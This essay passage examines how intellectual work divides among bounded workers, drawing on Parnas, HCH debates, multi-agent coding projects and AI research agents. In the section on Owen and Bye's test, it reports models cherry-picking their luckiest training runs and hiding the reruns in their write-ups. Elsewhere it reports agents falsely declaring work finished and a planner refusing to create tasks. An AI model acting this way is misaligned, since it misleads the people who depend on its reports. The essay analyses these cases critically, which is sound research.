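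Byrnes agrees that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. But in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. He thinks the project would collapse if 100 people replaced them and each spent a tenth of the time. Catching up alone would take much of the time available for design. If everyone needs four weeks to learn about the other parts, ten people with 50 weeks each have 460 weeks left for design in total, but 100 people with five weeks each have only 100.

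His example supports the need for a small team with a lot of shared knowledge, which is a weaker requirement than a single mind. A tree of fifteen-minute workers still couldn't share nearly that much knowledge.

### What a module can hide

David Parnas had replied to this kind of argument in 1972, in "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules". His example was a small program that makes an index. It takes each line of text, repeatedly moves the first word to the end to produce every rotation of the line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

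Parnas divided the program in two ways. The obvious way follows the order of the work, so that one module reads the lines, another makes the rotations, another sorts them and another prints them. All of these modules depend on how the text is laid out in memory, so if someone changes the layout, every module has to change. In the second version, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line seven, so a programmer can change the layout without telling anyone who works on the other modules.

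His rule was to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to build each module to hide one of them from the rest. With modules like these, a worker can ignore most of the system without losing anything.

Parnas argued that programmers should be shielded from the internal details of parts of the system they weren't building. Brooks at first thought that relying on this was a recipe for disaster. On OS/360, every programmer was supposed to see all the documentation. The project's workbook grew to about five feet thick, with around 150 pages of changes a day, and keeping it up to date took a significant part of everyone's working day. In the 1995 edition of his book, Brooks wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong.

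But someone still has to choose the modules, which means predicting what will change. Parnas chose them for the index program, which he estimated a good programmer could write in a week or two. Byrnes's teams also had natural modules, since lasers, chips and algorithms are different specialities, but some of the best solutions crossed those boundaries. A system can be nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, for everyday work but much less so when something unexpected goes wrong. Parnas therefore gives good reason to doubt that every worker needs to understand the whole, but he leaves open whether bounded workers could have chosen the modules.

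### Whether companies are a fair comparison

John Wentworth's harsh verdict on Relay reflected his broader view that ordinary companies already show how bad people are at dividing intellectual work. In one of his examples, a business owner needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would get a much better contract. He has seen the same thing with product designers who can program.

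A commenter objected that groups achieve things that individuals can't, and that the value of start-up companies rises roughly with their number of employees. Wentworth replied that 100 people can do more in a month than one person because they put in 100 times the hours, but that the relevant question was whether they can do it without anyone taking on a very large piece. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, but a plan for AI safety that depends on dividing everything can fail because of a single sub-problem that nobody can divide.

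Rohin Shah listed several differences between a company and a tree of AI workers. Employees often don't care much about the company's goals, whereas AI workers might just be trying to do the task. If every worker is a copy of one model, developers can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it everywhere, while a company has to train each new person. A tree can also be far larger than any company. If each worker asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers.

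Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if so much depended on it, the proposals should give it a more central place and people should test it urgently. The point about size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai concentrated on the workers' interests. Economists explain most of the inefficiency in organisations by assuming that people want different things, and most of it would vanish from their models if everyone wanted the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly not out for themselves, and they still had many coordination problems. He thought the hard part was often finding out who had contributed what, or how much something would burden somebody else.

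Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house for the estimated risk, which removed most of the need to negotiate. Wei Dai granted that finding out other people's costs takes detailed work, but said a tree with almost unlimited free labour could do it. He remained fairly sceptical of HCH for other reasons, and mainly thought Wentworth was too confident.

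Shared goals would remove office politics, but the laser engineer still wouldn't know that a different algorithm would solve the problem. Byrnes's example seems to be entirely about information. That makes Shah's second point the most important, since a good protocol might get the information to whoever needs it. Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and improve it. Wentworth thought a group of copies of himself would do fine, mainly because the group wouldn't use very many of them.

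Wentworth also described a danger that good intentions wouldn't prevent. A worker deep in the tree might return a wrong but very persuasive answer and claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know it. Each worker above decides what to pass on, so the most persuasive messages travel furthest. In an enormous tree, the message that reaches the top may be extremely persuasive for reasons unrelated to its truth.

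### Reading in parallel and writing in parallel

By 2025, companies were running AI agents that shared goals and followed a common protocol. Two of these companies published seemingly opposite advice within days of each other. In June, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, wrote a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Anthropic then explained how it had built a product out of many agents.

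Yan's usual example, also given in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent makes the background and another makes the bird. Both follow their briefs, but the first produces something that looks like a Mario game and the second draws a bird from a different game. Yan attributes the mismatch to the small, unwritten decisions about style or method in every action, which agents working at the same time make differently.

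Sending each subagent the main agent's full history helps, but two subagents working in parallel still can't see each other's choices. Yan therefore recommended that one agent do everything in sequence. When the history gets too long, another model can compress it, and Cognition trained one for this.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts subagents to research different parts. On the company's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

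This comparison was on unequal budgets. Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The research also consisted mostly of looking things up. One company's board has no effect on another's, so the subagents' findings were unlikely to conflict.

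The two companies agreed more than the titles suggest. Anthropic said teams of agents were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and gave most programming as an example. Yan did not object to subagents that only read code and report back. So both thought bounded workers could gather information but doubted they could make design decisions in parallel.

Cognition softened its position ten months later, and now says that a team of agents works if several contribute ideas but only one at a time makes changes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one of the most useful arrangements is to have a second agent review Devin's code without seeing the conversation that led to it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. It has a short context and no instructions to take for granted, so it questions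 things the first agent accepted. Devin then decides which complaints matter, based on what it knows the user wanted.

Here a bounded worker is useful partly because it knows less, but it also depends on a colleague who knows more. Cognition also uses manager agents that divide a week's work among other agents. In 2026 the company still listed as an open problem how an agent should pass a discovery to the other agents whose work it affects, even though it had a strong commercial reason to solve this. This is the same difficulty as with the weak group of stones in Go.

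### Shifts without memory

Even a single agent becomes a series of bounded workers if the project outlasts its context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with each one arriving with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software around a model that starts it, gives it tools and decides what it sees.)

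When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website with little further guidance, the model failed in two ways. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through, so the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in the project, a new session would find that a lot was working and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the rest. It writes a list of more than 200 features, such as a user being able to open a new chat and get a reply, and marks every one as failing. It also creates a progress file, a script that starts the program, and a version history, which records every change so later sessions can undo it. Each later session reads the progress file and recent history and checks that the basic functions still work. It then picks one unfinished feature,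 builds and tests it, and records what it did. The agents may change a feature's status but mustn't delete or rewrite the feature itself.

These notes are much better organised than the shared documents in Relay, because the feature list gives every newcomer a defined job and a way to tell whether they have finished it. The list also records much of what a designer would otherwise have to remember. But it was easier to write than most such lists because the website already existed. The tests also had gaps, since the agents couldn't see one kind of pop-up window through their testing tool, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs.

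In a later experiment, Anthropic asked for a program for making video games. A single agent built one that looked reasonable, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. A second version used three agents. One expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, another built the features in stages, and a third tested the program as a user would and reported faults. This version produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

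The single agent had missed a connection between two parts even though it had worked on both. Adding an agent that tested the whole program solved this, without that agent needing to know how the parts worked. But the more expensive version also had a far more ambitious specification and many more rounds of correction, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

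Newer models needed less of this structure. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up early as its context filled, so Anthropic had to clear the context and start afresh. Opus 4.5 could work in one continuous session, with automatic summaries of the earlier parts. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the separate stages, and the builder agent worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. Anthropic kept the planner because the builder attempted too little without it. It also kept the tester, which found that users couldn't move clips of sound along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

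### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project that went against most of Cognition's advice. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language, all changing the same code at the same time. No agent was in charge. Each session started with no memory of the others, and the agents could communicate only through the files they shared.

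An agent claimed a job by putting a small text file with the job's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with everyone else's, and deleted the claim. Agents also kept notes on progress and on approaches that had failed. Carlini let each agent decide what to do, and most picked what seemed the most obvious next problem.

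After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 50 lines and $10 per session. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. It is large and intricate, and no session lasted for more than a small part of the project.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He said they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

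Carlini solved this with GCC, a well-established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had built. If it didn't, the agents could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until they had narrowed down the source of the fault. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler built two particular files together, and another automatic search found those pairs.

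Mixing the two compilers deals very well with effects that depend on several parts, if a project has something like GCC. Nobody had to understand how the two files affected each other to find them. But the idea came from a person who could see why all sixteen agents were stuck.

The project also started with a lot of design knowledge. Carlini specified some of the structure, including how the compiler should represent a program internally, and Claude had learned about compilers in training. Claude had no internet access, but it didn't need to invent the theory that Naur's second group lacked. Simon Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, was generally impressed with the code and thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation more than an experimental one.

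The agents kept reimplementing existing functions, a mistake we should expect from workers who each know only part of the code. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the overall design. Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke code that had worked. He added stricter automatic checks, but still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with none. One component needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

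The later trouble looks rather like the decline of Naur's compiler after its original authors left. It might equally be a limit of the model, as Carlini interprets it. He didn't have a single agent build the same compiler sequentially with the same budget, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried to build a web browser with even more agents. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, its engineer Wilson Lin describes several arrangements that failed. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and repeatedly declared success. Next, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file, using a lock so that only one could change it at a time. They failed to release the lock, and twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took on difficult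 work.

Carlini's equal agents had managed with a similar system of claims. This may be because each failing test gave them a well-defined job, while the browser's agents also had to decide what the jobs were. The projects also used different models and software, so this is only a guess.

Lin then tried having one agent plan everything in advance, but the plan couldn't adapt when workers discovered problems. In another version, a single agent planned, supervised and merged everyone's work. That agent began pausing at random and refused to create more than a few tasks.

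In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the entire project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide that part again. Workers receive one task each, have no information about the larger system, and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a note with any concerns, discoveries and departures from the instructions. The planner can then change the plan.

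This is the closest any of these projects came to Christiano's tree. One important difference is that the planners continue from one task to the next, whereas workers in HCH each answer one question and then stop. Lin also had the agents rewrite their working notes instead of adding to them, so the work of catching up doesn't grow.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a system of agents that built a browser of over a million lines of code. The system ran for about a week without help and peaked at around 1,000 changes an hour. New agents could still understand the code well enough to improve it. The browser was an experiment that Cursor didn't intend anyone else to use. Lin didn't let the agents wait until everything was correct, because when he had required that, one small error stopped hundreds of them while they all tried to fix it. He accepted a small, steady number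 of errors and suggested a final pass to clean them up.

Brooks would probably have been most interested in the first version of the browser. It could display pages without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but its architecture couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames his initial instructions. When he told the agents to implement the published standards, they also spent a long time on features that hardly anyone uses. They didn't work out that a browser should be fast, so he had to write that down and set time limits.

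In a later run, the agents reorganised the program into many self-contained modules, much as Parnas would have advised. This left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days. So bounded workers can carry out a very large change to a design, but here the reasons for the change came at least partly from people who had watched the first version fail. Lin says that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans", though he is talking about the research as a whole and not only the browser.

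More recent projects have made such teams cheaper and given them more independence. In July 2026 Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared Cursor's old and new systems by having each build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. With better coordination, the new system achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. That weakens the efficiency reading for this kind of work, because some of the expense of dividing the work evidently came from dividing it badly.

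*Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (2026) describes how the programmer Oliver Zehentleitner built an application in 78 hours with seven agents, each in a separate session. One agent coordinated, and the others worked on areas such as user accounts, the user interface or a shared code library. The agents started after the planning was finished, and the project took 20 to 24 hours of his time.

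Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, wanted to see how a fully autonomous system behaves over a long period on a large project. He started Claude on a browser in early October, and seven weeks later the browser could display a post on the social network X. This goes well beyond what Cursor's single agent managed about a year earlier. But browsers, C compilers and databases like SQLite all have published specifications and existing programs to compare them with, so an agent that joins on the fortieth day can look up what the finished product should do, unlike anyone who worked on the first browser.

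## Research projects: taste, proofs and results no one person holds

Unlike Rašić's agents, which could look up what a finished browser does, researchers have no reference for the result they are trying to find, but they have long experience of dividing the search. Scientists mostly pass on their work in papers. Like a brief, a paper has to contain enough for a stranger to continue the work. How well papers do this is some guide to what bounded workers could do in research.

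### What papers leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory. In "The TEA Set" (1974), he reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had a working laser. It wasn't enough to talk to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one.

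Collins later found much the same with a measurement on sapphire crystals. A Moscow group had measured how long sapphire keeps vibrating, and for about twenty years Western groups couldn't match its figures. A Glasgow group matched them in 1999, after the two groups had visited each other. Collins gave several reasons why written instructions fail. Experimenters may do something important without realising that it matters, so it never gets into the paper. The writer and the reader may also worry about different variables, so the writer doesn't think to mention something that the reader doesn't know to ask about. That reader is like the Go worker who has never heard of the weak stones.

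Part of the laser builders' trouble was practical skill with equipment. An AI agent can avoid many of their difficulties by sending another agent the exact code it ran, though the two can still focus on different variables. Visits and conversations with the right person often determined whether a builder succeeded, so the builders seem to have needed someone to question, which requires much less contact than sharing one mind.

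The topologist William Thurston described a similar problem in mathematics, which needs no equipment. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he wrote that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. Explaining it in a talk takes an hour, and specialists need hours or days to understand it from a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In conversation, people draw, gesture and interrupt, and can go straight to whatever the listener is missing.

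Thurston learned this partly from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in the usual form. Within a few years most people had left the field. He thought his papers had given them results but not the way of thinking that produced them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent years writing lecture notes and teaching, and that field grew. He concluded that other mathematicians had wanted to learn how he thought more than they had wanted his proof.

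This is good evidence that papers are poor at conveying holistic understanding, but weaker evidence that no writing could, since lecture notes are also written. The quick explanation works because the two specialists already share years of training. Copies of one model share all their training, so short briefs may work better between them than between people, except for conveying what one copy has learned during the project.

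### A theorem in several hundred articles

The classification of finite simple groups is probably the best-known result that no single author proved. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem is that each of them either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred articles that total more than 10,000 pages.

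The proof divides well because it begins by assuming that the list is incomplete and taking $G$ to be the smallest simple group missing from it. Any simple group built from a part of $G$ is smaller, so it must be on the list, and every author can use this fact. The authors sorted the possibilities for $G$ by looking at its elements that, like a reflection, undo themselves when applied twice. One author might show that if these elements behave in a certain way, $G$ is on the list after all. One can state such a job in a paragraph, and the person who does it can ignore most of the other cases.

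Someone still had to find this way of dividing the problem. In 1972, after about two decades of work by many people, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme in lectures in Chicago, and kept track of it for years afterwards. Michael Aschbacher then got through many of the steps much faster than Gorenstein had expected. These people each covered a limited part of the project, but many spent their careers on it.

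The parts also affected one another. Mathematicians discovered 21 of the sporadic groups during the work, mostly between 1965 and 1975, and each discovery changed the list that everyone else was relying on. In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, although one large case existed only as an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than 1,000 pages. Other mathematicians had used the theorem throughout those years. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started a unified version of the proof, whose tenth volume appeared in 2023.

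People can hold and check a very large proof in pieces, as long as someone also checks that the pieces cover everything. The classification is weaker evidence on whether people with no overview could have found the proof.

### Polymath and the people who made the connections

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem through short public comments, with "no single individual having to think all that hard". This is close to the hope behind factored cognition. For the attempt, he chose the theorem that anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line, provided the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

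The group worked out the main argument in 37 days. By then 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments, totaling about 170,000 words. At normal reading speed, a newcomer would have needed more than 11 hours to catch up. Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, wrote summaries so that people could join without reading everything.

Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur studied the project in 2011. They found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, that almost everyone contributed something influential, and that leadership mattered. So Gowers's super-mathematician existed to some extent, but a few people who followed the whole discussion seem to have made many of the connections. Contributors could also read everything, unlike workers in HCH.

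A later Polymath project came closer to a real division of labour. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. His argument has three stages. The first measures how evenly primes are spread, the second uses that measurement to find how many numbers a certain pattern must contain, and the third looks for the narrowest pattern of that size. Each stage passes a single number to the next, so people could improve one without mastering the others, and everyone could see at once whether the final gap had shrunk. The Polymath group reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, reduced it to 600 with a different idea, and a group that included him then reached 246.

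Both new ideas came from individuals, while the group was very good at improving them. Someone had already identified what could be adjusted, and the group could quickly tell whether an adjustment helped, as with Simon's defective safe, in which each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting.

An earlier project, on a problem about sequences of plus and minus ones, stalled in 2010. Five years later Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, commented that a problem Tao was working on resembled it. Tao doubted the connection at first, then saw it was real and soon solved the stalled problem, using a step from the group's earlier work. Stroinski could write his short comment without knowing how to finish the proof, but it was useful only because it reached someone who knew both problems well.

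### Choosing between two ideas

Taste is easier to test when it is broken into separate judgements. It involves at least four: how much an answer would matter, whether this particular group can get one, what an experiment is likely to show, and when to give up. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided an AI company's research work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

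These judgements need different information. A model trained on a field's literature may already have learned how much a question matters to that field. A one-page list can probably cover the equipment, money and skills that decide whether a project is feasible. Deciding when to stop depends on the project's history, including what each failed attempt ruled out, so this judgement seems the most likely to need wide state.

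Researchers have mostly tested how well models predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model gets a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two competing ideas. It must predict which idea will score better. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. But GPT-4.1, trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and given the same tool, was right 77% of the time. It scored 64.4% on pairs about language processing, where human experts scored 48.9%, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

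A judge like this could be useful to a laboratory. Suppose eight ideas compete in a knockout, and the judge has the same chance $p$ of being right in every comparison. The best idea wins with probability $p^3$, which is 46% if $p$ is 0.77 and 26% if $p$ is 0.636. Picking at random would find it 12.5% of the time. (In practice the judge would do worse when two ideas are nearly equal.)

The experts may have scored low because the descriptions left out what they normally use, or because they are poor at this task. Either way, the trained model beat them using short descriptions, so part of taste can be exercised from a brief. Christiano's suggestion that a tree could relearn an expert's skill from data also looks more plausible here than it did for the laboratory with a few dozen past projects, because machine learning has thousands of published comparisons to learn from.

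But somebody else has already come up with both ideas in each pair, and both aim at the same benchmarks, so the judge never has to think of an idea or decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) goes further in one respect, by showing that small models trained for this job can match or beat much larger general ones. It uses results from public leaderboards and covers only language processing. The paper suggests using such models to shortlist ideas, but has too few experiments so far to show how much this would help.

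### Six days on an unpublished question

Agents that run whole projects have to make the other judgements too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

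They rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the human authors found their first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The work started to go wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches in small tests and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

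The agents could call on a reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Even with so little context, it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and it never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The main agent, which knew the project, responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. However, the reviewer listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and was usually too generous, giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

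The agents' failures aren't evidence that full context is insufficient for taste, because the agents didn't keep their whole history in view. The software compressed their contexts as they filled up, and a bug forced it to restart the session five times in the personality project and 14 times in the other. After each restart the agent had to go back to its project files, with a short note about the error. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because both projects failed in similar ways. The project with more restarts scored one point lower, but such a small difference between two papers on different subjects means very little.

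Lost context could well explain why the agents forgot instructions, such as when they exceeded the conference's page limit. It poorly explains why they settled on a method five hours into a six-day project, when they still had little history to lose. Less context might have improved some of these decisions, and the agents could have started fresh subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

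Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same problems. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little to test its best one properly. The researchers disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on early conclusions.

### A method the models had never seen

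Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

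On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It slowed training considerably, so at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If a useless method's scores vary at random around some average, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above that average. The models recognised that this would inflate their scores and did it anyway. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. This is a problem for any scheme that divides research, because a worker further up the tree usually sees the write-up and not the runs.

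Newer models that had learned about SDPO in training did better but still didn't match it, and neither did Claude Fable 5 when given the text of the paper. A whole paper is an unusually good brief for reproducing a method, but it wasn't enough here, as with the TEA laser. The models may, however, just have been bad at finding out why their early attempts failed.

Owen and Bye don't say in their summary how much of its own history each model could see as it worked. A project of this size very probably exceeds one context window, so their results are no better a test of a full-context reasoner than those of Kirgis and colleagues. Neither study can show whether short briefs caused the failures.

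### Sixty briefs about the zeta function

The most detailed record of AI research with divided context comes from mathematics. The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, which govern how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of them lie on one line, called the critical line. According to Anthropic, Claude raised the share of these zeros known to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% in August 2026, when the hypothesis was still unproved. Claude also produced a proof that a computer can check, and two outside experts examined the paper.

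Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is an account Claude wrote from the logs. One instance, the coordinator, talked with a human for 54 hours and did almost no mathematics. It launched 60 subagents, of which 58 ran. Each saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read, with no access to the conversation or the other agents. The coordinator usually read only an agent's final message. Of the launches, 30 were attacks on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused, 13 were for checking, and two produced the central ideas.

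The first idea came from another agent's failed attempt to build a structure in which a certain quantity is never negative. That agent had found dozens to hundreds of negative values. About twelve hours later, when the human asked for new directions, the coordinator realised that counting the negative values might limit the number of zeros off the line. It put this idea into a brief for an agent called E2.

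The brief had 6,135 characters, about fifteen times Ought's limit, and listed reports from three earlier agents to read first. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows E2 message by message. After fifty minutes, E2 argued that the correct version of the quantity was zero in every case anyone could compute, so the coordinator's plan couldn't work. An hour and a half later, it reversed the plan and counted positive values.

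The argument is fairly simple once someone has thought of it. Take a stretch with $N$ zeros, of which $a$ are distinct zeros on the line and the rest form $b$ symmetrical pairs off it. From the primes alone, E2 could compute a table of numbers with at least $P$ positive eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues measure how the table stretches space in different directions.) A zero on the line can account for only one positive eigenvalue, and so can a whole pair off the line. Apart from small errors at the ends of the stretch, this gives

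$$a+b\geq P,\qquad a+2b\leq N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\geq 2P-N.$$

E2 showed that $P$ is at least about three quarters of $N$, so at least half of the zeros are on the line.

The coordinator's first reaction to the proof was "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the proof to three agents and gave each a different part to attack, and none could see the others' work. They found one real gap, which two of them noticed, and one proposed a repair that a later agent made rigorous.

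The human then wrote "Push it to ⅔". The coordinator worked out that replacing three quarters with five sixths would be enough, since $2\times\frac{5}{6}-1=\frac{2}{3}$, but in its brief for the next agent it guessed wrongly about how to get there. That agent was silent for an hour and a half and ran experiments that contradicted the brief. About three hours after it started, it wrote a new inequality with a five-line proof. When the coordinator gave another agent only the statement of the inequality, that agent proved it in under two minutes.

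This clearly shows how much harder finding can be than checking. The inequality would have fitted into almost any brief, but nobody could include it until an agent had spent three hours discovering that it was the right one to prove.

The record also counts against the impossibility reading for mathematics of this kind, because agents with no view of the wider campaign supplied both mechanisms. But these agents had much looser limits than Ought's volunteers, since each had one subject, several earlier reports and hours of uninterrupted thought. And it was the coordinator, which had been on the project for about 21 hours, that connected one agent's obstacle to another agent's task.

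E2 could reject its instructions because it knew what they were for. A human transistor, who knew only the procedure, would have kept measuring a quantity that was always zero. This kind of division let the worker know the purpose of the task, but it required longer briefs.

About ten days earlier, a separate effort had used around a thousand short-lived agents to generate and criticise ideas. It left a list of 106 ideas that had survived its tests, but the coordinator found no partial proof among them. According to Claude's account, no part of the two successful arguments came from that effort's output, though the list may have prompted the coordinator's idea about negative values. Giving fewer agents more time seems to have worked better, but the two efforts differed in too many ways to be sure. The logs also omit the models' private reasoning, where both discoveries seem to have happened.

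### Proofs without a record of the search

Anthropic has published much less about how its models reached later, larger results. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the result the next day with several proof-checking programs.

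The best available account of the search is short. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search himself, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This sounds like a person with an overview working with a capable partner, though no one has disclosed how many instances of Claude took part, what each one could see, or whether they passed the work on through notes.

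The finished proof is too big for one worker. At ten tokens a line, it comes to 170 million tokens, far more than current models can take in at once. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. The main idea might still be small enough for one worker to understand, because formal proofs spell out much that mathematicians take for granted.

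The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which followed in December, is only five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, and the counterexample is an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits an internal Claude research model with the counterexample, and Anthropic's researchers with confirming the argument and improving its presentation. It is also undisclosed whether the model found the counterexample in one long line of reasoning or after thousands of parallel attempts. The paper's length doesn't show which, because a five-page proof can follow a very long search.

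Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is shorter still. It is a function that fits into one social media post, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains. According to the conjecture, a function built from polynomials is reversible if a certain measure of how it stretches space is the same everywhere and isn't zero. To check the counterexample, someone works out that this measure is always −2 and that several inputs give the same output. One of Ought's fifteen-minute workers could probably do that with a computer, without knowing how Alpöge found the function.

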